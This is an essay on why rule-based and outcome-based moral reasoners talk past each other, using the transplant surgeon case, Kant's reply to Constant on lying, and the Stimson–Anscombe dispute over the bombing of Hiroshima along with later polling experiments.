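# Rule-based and outcome-based reasoning in moral disagreement, and why the two sides talk past each other

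## How judging by rules differs from judging by outcomes

Consequentialism and deontology are the two best-known families of theory about what makes an act right or wrong. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives. Utilitarians, who measure outcomes by happiness or welfare, belong to this family. Deontologists, who cite Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) more often than any other philosopher, hold that some acts are wrong, or required, for reasons other than the value of their outcomes. People commonly reason in both ways outside philosophy. The same person may support a speed limit because it saves lives and oppose torture because nobody should do that to anybody, without noticing that their reasoning has changed.

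When two people disagree about an act, one may cite the lives saved while the other replies that the act is murder, and each thinks the other has missed an obvious point. This happens partly because judging by outcomes and judging by rules use different information. The difference is easiest to see when each is written out as a procedure.

### Two procedures

A consequentialist compares what each available act would bring about and picks the act with the best outcome. Consequentialists disagree about how to rank outcomes. Some count only pleasure and pain, some count satisfied desires, and others care about how evenly welfare is spread. Some treat respect for rights as one of the goods, so that a world with fewer violations ranks above a world with more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that, however they define the good, they agree that an act is right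 only insofar as it produces the most good. The good is also "agent-neutral" on this view, meaning that everyone has the same reason to promote it.

A deontologist first rules out certain acts, such as killing an innocent person and perhaps fraud and torture, even when they would produce a good result. The deontologist then compares the outcomes of the remaining acts. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a version of this approach, in which outcome-based reasoning applies unless there is a special duty or permission.

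Deontologists do consider consequences, though people often say they don't. A deontological doctor choosing between two drugs compares survival rates like any other doctor. If two people were drowning on one side of a boat and one on the other, and there was only one rope, most deontologists would throw it to the two. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers create no duty to save the many, because deaths do not add up, since each person suffers only his or her own. Most deontologists reject that conclusion.

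The procedures also differ in how much choice they leave. A simple consequentialist must choose the act with the best outcome. Deontologists usually add permissions, so that a parent may save her own child even if she could have saved two strangers' children instead. A deontologist can therefore find several acts acceptable in the same situation.

### The surgeon

Philosophers have a standard case in which judging by rules and judging by outcomes give different answers. Five patients are dying of organ failure, and their surgeon also has a healthy patient whose organs would save all five. May she kill the healthy patient and transplant the organs?

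The consequentialist answers yes, provided that the killing has no effects other than one death and five rescues. In a real hospital, somebody would find out, patients would stay away from surgeons, and some of the transplants would fail. The surgeon might also be able to wait until one of the five dies and use that patient's organs for the other four. Consequentialists appeal to such facts to explain why real surgeons should never do it. The thought experiment stipulates that none of these facts apply, so the simple consequentialist has to say that the surgeon is obliged to kill.

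The deontologist excludes killing from the surgeon's options because of a constraint, which is a rule against doing a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Almost everyone who hears the case condemns the surgeon. Deontologists take that reaction as evidence for their view, but they disagree about what explains it.

Some people who judge by rules appeal to agent-relative reasons, which are reasons that refer to the person who has them. The claim that there should be less killing gives everybody the same reason, whereas the rule "I must not kill" gives a surgeon a reason about her own conduct. She cannot satisfy it by arranging for less killing overall. A parent's duty to her own child is also agent-relative, since it binds her and not the neighbours.

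Others stress the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Holding a baby's head under water is killing, while walking past a baby face down in a puddle is failing to save it. Both are terrible, but on this view the strict rule covers only killing. The surgeon kills one person if she operates and lets five die if she refuses. The case is a hard test because all six are her patients, so she owes the five her care as well.

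A third explanation, which has a long history in Catholic theology as the doctrine of double effect, distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. A harm is a means if the plan needs it to succeed, and a side effect if the planner foresees it but does not need it. We can tell which it is by imagining the victim gone. Without the healthy patient, the surgeon has no organs and the five die, so his death is her means. But if a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where one is standing, the five would still live if that one worker jumped clear, so his death is a side effect. Some deontologists set intentions aside and ask only whether the rescue needed anyone's body and whether that person consented. The two tests give the same result for the surgeon, but different results if the bystander diverts the trolley out of hatred for the man on the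 side track, because he intends the death but does not need it to save the five.

None of these distinctions is secure. James Rachels and Shelly Kagan have argued that the difference between doing harm and allowing it has no moral weight of its own, and critics who share their view say that someone who lets a person die when rescue would be easy is as much to blame as a killer. Jonathan Bennett doubted that anyone can distinguish intending a death from foreseeing it with certainty. There is also something unattractive about a surgeon who keeps her hands clean while five people die, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many readers find a "narcissistic flavor" in theories centered on the agent's own purity. People who accept these criticisms mostly become consequentialists, and then have to explain away their horror at a surgeon who kills one patient to save five.

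### Five, a thousand, a million

One body cannot supply a thousand transplants, so we have to change the case to put more lives at stake. Suppose the healthy patient's marrow is the only source of a cure for an epidemic, and taking enough of it will kill him. Without the cure, a thousand people will die, or a million.

Deontologists disagree about whether high stakes can ever justify breaking a constraint. Absolutists hold that they can't, while threshold deontologists hold that they can if breaking it would prevent enough harm.

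| | Five saved | A thousand saved | A million saved | Facts that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Kill, if nothing else follows | Kill | Kill | Poor odds of success, another source of organs or of the cure, wider damage such as a collapse of trust in hospitals |
| Absolutist | Do not kill | Do not kill | Do not kill | Facts about the act: the patient is already dead, or the procedure would not in fact kill him |
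| Threshold deontologist | Do not kill | Depends on where the threshold lies | Kill, unless the threshold is extremely high | Facts about the act, and the size of the harm prevented |

A consequentialist's verdict is most sensitive to evidence when few lives are at stake. If each life counts equally and nothing else matters, killing one person to save *n* others is worth it only when the chance of success is greater than 1/*n*. The surgeon needs better than a 20 per cent chance to save five patients, but only better than a 0.1 per cent chance to save a thousand. Learning that such transplants fail nine times in ten would reverse her decision about the five, because she would save only half a life on average, but learning the same about the cure would not change her decision about the thousand.

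An absolutist's verdict stays the same however bad the consequences become. Kant wrote "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done, and many readers think this is enough to refute the view. Absolutists answer that a terrible result does not make a wrong act right. Some also join Taurek in denying that a million deaths form one enormous harm, since no single person suffers it. But if deaths cannot be added together, it is hard to see why anyone should divert the trolley from five workers to one, or even why it would be bad to divert it from one to five. Absolutists also need to explain how their rules apply to risk. Every operation carries some chance of killing the patient, and deontologists have only recently begun to ask what a constraint requires of someone who does not know whether her act will break it.

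Threshold deontologists avoid the charge of fanaticism, but they have to explain where the threshold lies and why it is, for example, a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Some use a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs more to justify it (stepping on a snail has a lower threshold than stepping on a baby), but they still have to justify where each threshold falls. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander found an odder consequence. If the threshold is a thousand and 999 people have the disease, the surgeon may not kill. If somebody then infects one more person, who will recover with the rest once the cure exists, the surgeon may kill. An act that endangers an extra person and helps nobody has made the killing permissible. In practice, threshold deontologists tend to set the threshold so high that they agree with absolutists in almost every real case and disagree only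 about catastrophes.

### What evidence can settle

As the table's last column shows, evidence about outcomes can reverse the consequentialist's verdict but not the absolutist's. If an absolutist shows that killing patients for their organs would drive patients away from hospitals, the consequentialist has a reason to change her mind. But the absolutist would still judge the killing wrong even if a consequentialist showed that it was certain to save a million people without doing any other harm.

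The absolutist still has not won the argument. When he says "it is murder", he may mean that the killing is wrongful, in which case he has assumed the point that the consequentialist disputes. Or he may mean only that the surgeon would be intentionally killing an innocent person. The consequentialist agrees with that description but denies that it settles whether the killing is wrong. She commits the same fallacy if she argues that no rule should stand in the way because five deaths are worse than one. She has then assumed that outcomes decide what is right, which the deontologist denies.

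Other kinds of argument can still change the absolutist's mind. Someone might show him that the rule does not cover the act because the patient is already dead, or attack the rule itself, for instance by arguing that he cannot defend the distinction between killing and letting die on which it depends. When the absolutist warns that hospitals would empty, the consequentialist may fairly ask whether that is why he objects, since the absolutist would condemn the surgeon just as firmly if they stayed full.

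Many moral disputes are about facts rather than about whether to judge by rules or outcomes. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, separates disputes that stem from beliefs about a practice's effects from "radical" ones, which would survive even if both sides had every relevant fact and reasoned without error. Two consequentialists who differ over the surgeon probably disagree about the facts. A dispute between a consequentialist and an absolutist seems much more likely to be radical, although philosophers disagree about how many real disputes are, and few of the empirical studies were designed to measure this.

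### Different senses of "wrong"

People say that two sides are talking past each other in at least three situations: when they use a word in different senses, when they offer reasons that cannot count as reasons under the other's way of judging, and when they answer different questions. The first is the most radical, because it could mean that the two sides do not disagree at all. If a consequentialist uses "wrong" to mean "fails to produce the best outcome" and a deontologist uses it to mean "breaks a moral rule", then "the killing is wrong" can be true when one of them says it and false when the other does. They would be like two people arguing over whether the president is corrupt while thinking of different countries.

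Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons built a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, around this possibility. They were targeting a theory, associated with Richard Boyd and David Brink, that moral words work like the names of natural kinds. "Water" refers to whatever substance people's use of the word has been tracking, which turned out to be H2O. On a distant planet where the rivers held a different liquid, "water" would refer to that liquid. Moral words, on this theory, likewise refer to whatever natural property regulates people's use of them.

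In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) compare humans, who would all settle on a consequentialist theory after ideal reflection, with Martians, who would all settle on a deontological one. Because different properties regulate the two vocabularies, the theory of meaning implies that the human "wrong" and the Martian "wrong" differ in meaning, as the two words for water do. It follows that a human and a Martian who quarrel over a killing do not really disagree. Horgan and Timmons find this absurd, because they think that if the two peoples met, they would translate each other's moral words and start arguing. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* says this intuition is so strong because "good" plays the same role in both communities, guiding their decisions and their resentments.

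Horgan and Timmons concluded that the theory of meaning should be rejected. They suspected that the situation also exists on Earth, and gave the example of Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, two Harvard philosophers who disagreed about whether government may tax people to pay for welfare. Each had thought his position through and knew the relevant facts, and more reflection seemed unlikely to lead them to agree.

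Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the argument's assumption that people who genuinely disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Two people disagree, they say, if they accept things that make incompatible demands, even if their sentences don't contradict each other. They borrow an example from a sports radio debate in which two callers argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both knew the horse's record, but one used "athlete" in a sense that includes animals and the other did not, so each said something true in his own sense. They still disagreed about how to use a word that carries praise. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a usually unspoken dispute about which concept a word should express. Similarly, two officials who argue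 over whether waterboarding is "torture" may be using different definitions, and which definition prevails affects what happens to prisoners.

They then discuss a version of Moral Twin Earth in which a utilitarian called Bob and a Kantian called Chris argue about whether it can be morally right to lie for the sake of human happiness. Even if "morally right" means different things to Bob and Chris, they still disagree about which of the two concepts should guide people in deciding how to live. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, similarly argues that a visitor who had mastered both moral vocabularies and knew every truth expressible in either would still have to decide which one to consult before acting.

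Plunkett and Sundell do not claim that all moral disputes are negotiations over words, and they concede that the most basic terms, such as "good" and "right", are the hardest to treat this way. Their narrower result is enough for the surgeon's case. She will either operate or not, so someone who says "operate" and someone who says "don't" have a real conflict even if they mean different things by "wrong".

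### Reasons that do not count

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives the best-known account of moral disagreement between sides that share no common standard. He observed that modern moral debates never end, because each side reasons competently from its own premises and the two sets of premises have nothing in common against which anyone could weigh them. He called such arguments incommensurable, a term he took from Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions. The New York Review of Books summarizes his diagnosis as "we argue past one another", using fragments of older ethical traditions that have lost the settings in which they made sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* calls the result a "culture of emotivism", in which people use moral language to try to change each other's attitudes while appearing to give objective reasons.

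This claim differs from the one about Moral Twin Earth, as Horgan and Timmons point out in a note. MacIntyre's disputants use different concepts under different names, with rights on one side and utility on the other. Everybody understands both "the patient has a right not to be killed" and "five lives against one". But a consequentialist who ranks outcomes by welfare alone cannot take the right into account, and the number of lives saved makes no difference to an absolutist once the killing is ruled out.

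MacIntyre's claim seems correct about the surgeon's case, where a pure consequentialist faces an absolutist, but it is too strong as a description of moral argument in general. Threshold deontologists count lives when the number at stake is high enough, and deontologists of every sort count them when no constraint applies. A consequentialist who includes respect for rights among the goods can also count the violation, though only as one bad thing to weigh against others. These people share a partial measure, which stops working in particular cases. MacIntyre himself argued against relativists that there are rational ways of overcoming incommensurability, as Fuller explains in *Incommensurability*.

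### Different questions

The two sides could sometimes accept each other's answers if they noticed that they were answering different questions. "Hospitals must never allow this" is a claim about policy, while "In this one case it would save more people" is a claim about an act. A consequentialist can hold both, since a policy of permitting such killings might do enormous harm. Blame raises the same difficulty. Some deontologists hold that a person who tortures an innocent man to save a thousand lives acts wrongly and yet deserves praise for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this combination odd. Anyone who holds it will agree with a consequentialist that the torturer deserves praise, but disagree about whether the torture was wrong. They can argue for a long time if neither says whether they are judging the person or the act.

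A famous exchange from the 1790s illustrates some of these differences. In 1796 the French politician and writer Benjamin Constant attacked the principle that people must always tell the truth, and a German translation appeared the following year. Constant wrote that an unnamed "German philosopher" had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in your house. According to the introduction to a later translation of Kant's reply, *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, Constant had told the journal's editor that he meant Kant. Constant objected that a duty of truthfulness without exceptions would make society impossible. He also argued that a duty to one person corresponds to that person's right, so nobody owes the truth to a man who means to use it to injure others.

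Kant answered in 1797 with *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, in which he defended the principle without exception. He argued that when a person cannot avoid answering yes or no, truthfulness is a "sacred unconditional command of reason". The liar may do no wrong to the murderer, but he wrongs humanity in general, because he does what is in his power to make people's statements worthless and so to undermine every right that depends on a contract.

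Kant then also considered what might happen. If you honestly say that your friend is at home, he may have slipped out unnoticed, so the murderer will miss him, or the neighbours may arrive and seize the murderer while he is searching the house. If you lie and say that your friend has gone out, and he really has, the murderer may meet him on the road and kill him. In that case you "might with justice be accused as the cause of his death".

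Kant's argument is about who must answer for an accident, not about which choice is likely to turn out better. He held that the liar is responsible for all the consequences of the lie, however unforeseen, while public justice can find no fault with the person who told the truth. If telling the truth happens to bring about the friend's death, that is a harm, but Kant insisted that causing harm by accident differs from doing someone a wrong. As an argument about outcomes, the passage is weak. Kant picked the accidents that suited him and never asked how likely they were, and a lie will usually give the friend a better chance. A consequentialist can therefore read the whole passage and find nothing in it that bears on whether to lie.

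Constant and Kant may also have been discussing different questions. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) places Kant's reply in the philosophy of law rather than ethics and says it rests on the harm lying does to contracts. The essay calls that argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that Michaelis published in Göttingen in 1750. On this reading, Constant was asking whether a decent person may lie to save a friend, while Kant was addressing whether a legal order can recognise a right to lie.

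## The atomic bombing of Hiroshima: whether the numbers matter at all

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Japan offered to surrender on 10 August. Henry Stimson, who as Secretary of War had recommended the bombing to President Harry Truman, defended it in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947 by counting lives. In 1956 the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe condemned it in a pamphlet that accepted much of his count. The two arguments barely overlap, although they concern the same order and mostly the same facts.

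### Stimson's count

An official U.S. Army history (1957) calls Stimson's article the first authoritative explanation of the decision. History News Network reports that the Truman administration commissioned the article to quiet public doubts, that McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it, and that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, helped edit it.

In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) started from the war aim of Japan's prompt and complete surrender. In July 1945 Japan still had about five million men under arms and five thousand suicide aircraft, and he saw no sign that its leaders would surrender unconditionally. The Americans planned to tighten the blockade, step up the air raids, land on the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November and invade the main island of Honshu the following spring. Stimson expected the major fighting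 to last until late 1946 at the earliest. He had heard that it might cause "over a million casualties, to American forces alone", and he expected Japanese losses to be much larger.

Stimson argued that the bomb would give Japan's rulers a shock that ordinary bombing had not. The fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had caused more casualties than Hiroshima, and Japan had fought on. His advisers had considered giving a detailed warning or exploding a bomb over an uninhabited area, but a bomb might fail in front of the enemy, the Americans had very few, and the scientists on his panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Stimson concluded that bombing a city would save many times as many lives, American and Japanese, as it took. He wrote that the decision killed over a hundred thousand Japanese and called it "our least abhorrent choice".

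Almost every premise here is a claim about what happened or would have happened, so historians can test it. Stimson's figure of a million American casualties is the best known and the least well supported. Casualties include the wounded, but many people later repeated the number as if it meant deaths. In 1986 the historian Barton Bernstein drew attention to a June 1945 estimate by the Joint War Plans Committee for the American chiefs of staff. The committee expected 193,500 casualties, including 40,000 deaths, from landings on southern Kyushu and then on the plain around Tokyo. D. M. Giangreco and Richard Frank, who defend higher figures, reply that the Army's manpower planners were preparing for much heavier losses and that Japan reinforced Kyushu over the summer. At the committee's ratio of roughly one death to five casualties, Stimson's million would mean some 200,000 American dead. The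 committee's estimate of 40,000 deaths is well below the death toll of the two bombs, but this does not refute Stimson, because he was also counting the Japanese whom an invasion would have killed, and people were dying in Japanese-occupied Asia for as long as the war went on.

The United States may not have had to choose between invading and bombing. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, notes that he and others insisted after the war that they had faced this choice, although matters were less settled in the spring of 1945. Stimson's own article also gives some reason for doubt. In July he had advised Truman that Japan would be substantially more likely to surrender if the Allies said they did not rule out a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty. Their ultimatum did not mention the emperor, and after the bombs they accepted a surrender that implicitly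 let him stay. Stimson also cites a United States Strategic Bombing Survey report to support his view that the bomb was decisive, but the report concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, without the bombs, an invasion or a Soviet attack. Bernstein, among others, has since criticized this conclusion as overconfident. Historians also disagree about whether the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August mattered more than the bombs. If the Survey was right, Stimson's argument fails by its own standard, because the bombs averted no invasion.

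Stimson's article departs from a plain count of lives in one sentence, where he says that his chief purpose was to win while losing as few soldiers as possible from "the armies which I had helped to raise". This is an agent-relative reason, since it refers to his own soldiers. A consequentialist who gives every life equal weight could not rank an American conscript above a Japanese schoolchild. Stimson never says how he would have chosen if saving the most American soldiers had meant losing more lives overall.

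### What Anscombe granted

When Oxford University proposed to give Truman an honorary degree in 1956, Anscombe spoke against it in the assembly that had to approve it, and lost with only a handful of supporters. She then had her argument printed, sold it for a shilling, and dedicated it to the others who had voted no.

Anscombe (1956), in *Mr. Truman's Degree*, conceded the claim that Stimson had worked hardest to defend. She agreed that, given the conditions, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. Otherwise the Allies would have invaded, very many soldiers on both sides would have died, the Japanese might well have massacred their prisoners, and ordinary bombing would have killed large numbers of civilians. But she objected to the conditions themselves. The Allies had insisted on unconditional surrender and disregarded Japan's approaches about a negotiated peace, and she called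 that insistence "the root of all evil". This objection addresses Stimson's own argument about consequences, since the Allies had to invade only if they would accept nothing less. Stimson's answer was that the Japanese proposals were vague and would have let Japan keep important conquests.

Anscombe's main argument against the bombing does not depend on any casualty estimate. She argues that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, and that the men who ordered the bombing chose to kill the innocent as a means to Japan's surrender. They therefore ordered murder, which nobody may do whatever it achieves. She could accept Stimson's figure of a million, or ten million, without changing her conclusion. She raised the obvious objection herself, asking what you would do if you had to choose between boiling one baby and letting a disaster befall a thousand people,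 "or a million people, if a thousand is not enough". On her premises, boiling the baby would be murder however many people it saved.

Anscombe's view does leave room for killing civilians in war. She was no pacifist, and thought that pacifism did harm by teaching people that all killing is equally wicked, so that once they decide to fight, "seeing no way of avoiding 'wickedness', they set no limits to it". By "the innocent" she meant people who are not taking part in the wrong that the attacker has a right to stop. Soldiers, their supply lines and arms factories are legitimate targets, but people who grow crops or make clothes are not. An air force that attacks munitions works and dockyards as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people. She denied that this is murder, because their deaths are side effects, but she thought that carelessness about side effects can make such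 an attack murder. She printed a letter from a Dutch reader about the British bombing of the sea dykes in Zeeland, which had drowned families who could not escape.

Stimson wrote that both cities were working parts of the war effort, Hiroshima as an army headquarters and Nagasaki as a port with large war factories. His own account makes it hard to believe that the civilian deaths were side effects of attacks on those targets. The committee that advised him recommended a war plant surrounded by houses and other buildings "most susceptible to damage". A planner who wanted only to destroy the plant would have had no reason to ask for the houses. The committee also rejected a demonstration in an empty place, and Stimson called the bomb a psychological weapon. If we imagine the inhabitants gone, as in the test for the surgeon's patient, the bomb would have lost most of its power to shock.

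Jonathan Bennett objected to this kind of reasoning. He argued that a bomber who wants to frighten a government into surrender needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths are not strictly his means. But this argument would excuse nearly any murder committed for its effect on an audience. It is probably better evidence that the test needs careful wording than that the bombing of Hiroshima passes it.

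Anscombe's opponents at Oxford also tried to minimize what Truman had done. In her account, the historian Alan Bullock argued that Truman had not made the bombs or decided alone, and had merely signed the order. She said that this defence would not have been well received at Nuremberg. Wiseman argues that such disputes shaped *Intention*, the book Anscombe was writing in the same period about what makes an act intentional. A man who signs a paper is moving a pen, but he may also be having a city destroyed. If he knows this and wants it for the sake of a surrender, he cannot truthfully say that he meant only to move the pen.

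### Refusing to argue

Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) introduced the term "consequentialism" in its present use. In it, she criticized every well-known English moral philosopher since Henry Sidgwick for allowing that killing the innocent might be right if the consequences were serious enough. Her example was getting a man executed when the court knows he is innocent. If someone really thinks, in advance, that it is an open question whether to rule out such an act, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

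The remark sounds like a refusal to think, but the phrase "quite excluded from consideration" applies to the act. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* instead reads her as wanting to exclude the person from discussion, and says that such an attitude can lead quickly to dogmatism. Her remark is also limited to someone who questions the exclusion "in advance". In a footnote she says that someone who is tempted to do such a thing in a real emergency is merely "a normally tempted human being". The footnote also discusses a case somebody put to her, in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She doubted that giving in to people who would make such a demand would avert the war, and objected that the case assumes only two courses are open. The government might, for example, pretend to agree and arrange for the prisoner to escape.

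Part of the refusal follows from her view. A just person, as she describes one, never treats the execution of an innocent man as an option to be weighed, much as some people will not contemplate selling a kidney. Someone who agreed to examine the benefits case by case would already have given up that disposition. *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?* connects this refusal with moral bedrock, the point at which justification comes to an end. Forma de Vida offers a related defence, taken from the philosopher Cora Diamond, on which "killing the innocent as a means is murder" is a reminder of what the word "murder" means. Truman's defenders did not dispute that principle but failed to apply the word to him, and a person who has lost sight of a concept needs a reminder of it more than a proof.

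However, a philosopher can discuss whether a rule against killing has a good basis without being at all willing to deliberate about killing someone, and Anscombe did so in both the pamphlet and the essay. In the essay she even allows that someone can reasonably ask whether one might ever need to commit injustice. *The Five Characters at Essay's End* (Plato and Reibsamen, 2022) examines the different people she presents as answering that question. She also admits that philosophy lacks the account of human nature and flourishing that would show why a person needs to be just, and that it cannot supply one for now. Frey (2020), in *Revisiting Modern Moral Philosophy*, finds the essay's unity in the thought that any sound account of practical reason needs absolute prohibitions, but recognizing that need does not prove it.

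So Anscombe's refusal is consistent, and it would be a mistake in reasoning only if she had offered it as a reason. But it doesn't help someone who sincerely asks why the prohibition should hold when a million lives depend on it. That person learns only that the question is a bad sign, and will probably go back to Stimson's argument.

### Why each side thinks the other is blind

Thomas Nagel, who wrote during the Vietnam War and acknowledged a large debt to Anscombe, tried to give the doubter more. He thought that most people feel the pull of both sides. In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) writes that utilitarianism gives priority to "what will happen" and absolutism to "what one is doing". If you look at what will happen, the absolutist seems to be choosing the greater of two evils. But if you look at what you would be doing, as the absolutist does, the utilitarian's mistake was to consider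 the massacre an option at all, so checking his arithmetic will not reveal it.

Nagel then tries to show the utilitarian why the absolutist, like the surgeon, must not commit murder even to prevent other murders. He traces the prohibition to relations between persons, not to the absolutist's wish to keep his soul pure, since murder could stain him only if something were already wrong with it. Hostile treatment of someone has to respond to something about that person. If a man is throwing grenades at you, you may shoot him, but you may not machine-gun his wife and children to distract him. Nagel calls the second act "Hiroshima on a smaller scale". By "innocent" he means currently harmless, so the prohibition protects a wicked hairdresser who supports the enemy government but not a kindly conscript driving a tank towards you.

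Nagel also tests an act by what one could say to its victim. A rescuer can tell a man on a sinking ship that saving the others requires leaving him behind. Nagel thinks nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that "we have to incinerate you" to give their government an incentive to surrender.

The utilitarian will reply that he could say exactly this, and that a reasonable victim would see its force. Nagel anticipates this reply and answers that such a justification is addressed to the world at large, whereas someone who treats a person horribly owes a justification to that person in particular. He admits that the suggestion needs much more development, but it does at least identify what the two sides disagree about. The utilitarian sees himself, in Nagel's phrase, as a "benevolent bureaucrat" distributing benefits to countless people, while the absolutist sees himself as one small person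 dealing with others. Truman was both an administrator and an individual, which may be why neither picture of his decision looks plainly false.

Nagel's position is less absolute than Anscombe's. He thinks it may become impossible to keep to the prohibition when the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", but that breaking it would still not be all right. A person may sometimes have no course free of guilt, a situation Nagel calls a moral blind alley. A threshold deontologist, by contrast, normally says that the killing becomes permissible once enough is at stake.

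### Supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer proposed the best-known threshold for overriding the rule against attacking civilians in war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and set two conditions. The danger must be imminent, and it must be unusual and horrifying, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. Walzer thought that Britain met both conditions for a time after the fall of France in 1940, when Nazi Germany seemed close to winning and Britain could strike back only with bombers. By 1942 the emergency was passing, and he condemned the later raids on German cities, which made up most of the bombing.

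Walzer condemned Hiroshima as well. The United States did not face defeat in 1945, and it would have invaded Japan to obtain unconditional surrender. He thought the Americans owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation first, and he called bombing the city without one a "double crime". His threshold therefore differs from the thousand or million lives in the surgeon case. Saving a large number of soldiers does not meet it, because it depends on the kind of disaster threatened as well as the number of deaths.

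Critics call any such threshold arbitrary and ask why the rule protecting civilians should give way in 1940 but not in 1943, or for the destruction of a nation but not for a million deaths. Governments at war are also poor judges of their own danger. C. A. J. Coady has objected that Walzer's exception favours states, since a stateless people or a revolutionary movement could claim to face extinction too, and few who excuse British bombing would excuse terrorism on the same ground.

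Defenders reply that a boundary can be vague without being arbitrary. Nobody can name the minute at which dusk becomes night, but midnight is clearly night. Anscombe used the same reasoning against people who rejected any line between combatants and the innocent because nobody can draw an exact one. She called their argument absurd, because some cases fall well to one side. If the boundary is vague, no single extra victim makes the difference in the puzzle about infecting the thousandth patient. But enough extra victims would, so the puzzle remains in a more gradual form.

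The vagueness reply explains why we may not know where the threshold is, but not why there should be one. For that, Walzer has to rely on the special horror of losing a whole political community. He also holds that leaders who bomb civilians in a supreme emergency are guilty of killing them even though they had to do it, so the rule still applies after they have broken it. An absolutist will say that Walzer concedes her point by calling these leaders guilty, while a consequentialist will ask why anyone should feel guilty for doing what he had to do. Both complaints seem fair, though a person who thinks that the rule and the catastrophe both matter may have to live with them.

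### What Americans tell pollsters

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). A poll that November offered more choices. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that 53.5 per cent supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7 per cent wished that the United States had used many more before Japan could surrender. People in the second group can hardly have been trying to minimize deaths. In a 2015 poll commissioned by the political scientist Scott Sagan, 46 per cent called the bombing the right thing to do. In a Pew Research Center telephone survey the same year, 56 per cent called it justified, so wording and method matter. In Pew's June 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults, 35 per cent said that it was justified, 31 per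 cent said that it was not, and 33 per cent were not sure.

Support has fallen, but these questions never made anyone choose between Japanese civilians and American soldiers. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a survey experiment that posed a similar choice. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must either send troops to Tehran, with the loss of 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another. About 60 per cent approved of the strike in each version. Sagan and Valentino's summary of the same title for CISAC, a Stanford research centre, adds that 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing attack that would also kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan and Valentino wrote that large majorities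 do not treat noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies must not target civilians, as a firm limit.

The flat 60 per cent fits neither procedure. People who treated civilian immunity as a constraint would have rejected the strike at both numbers. People who counted all lives equally would also have rejected it, since it kills five civilians for each soldier saved in the first version and a hundred in the second. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported that Sagan told an audience the small drop in support at two million was statistically insignificant. That finding needs some care, because Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample size in the authors' early newspaper summary as 620. A group of 200 people has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a survey with groups of that size could miss a modest fall in support, but not one large enough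 to suggest that respondents were weighing two million deaths against 20,000.

Support for the strike rose with belief in retribution and approval of the death penalty, and a large majority of those who favoured it said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. This suggests that these supporters accepted the rule against killing the innocent but did not count the victims as innocent. The victims would still be innocent under Nagel's definition, which equates innocence with present harmlessness, and under Anscombe's. Other respondents may have felt, as Stimson did, that Americans owe more to their own soldiers. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein argue in *Greater Goods* (2020), a study of moral values and attitudes to nuclear weapons, that researchers have defined morality too narrowly, and that loyalty to one's group and a desire for just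 punishment can lead people to support a nuclear strike on moral grounds. If so, some supporters of the strike are reasoning by rules as much as its opponents are, and a pollster who classes every "yes" as a calculation of outcomes will misread them.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment and thought that the forced choice had produced much of the result. When people could answer in their own words, UMass Amherst reports, most rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Like Anscombe on the hydrogen bomb case, they objected that somebody had decided for them that only two courses were open. Over 80 per cent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack, and those who agreed were less likely to approve of the strike. *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019), which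 one of the two researchers wrote for Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that mentioning the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians in war, reversed the result for saturation bombing.

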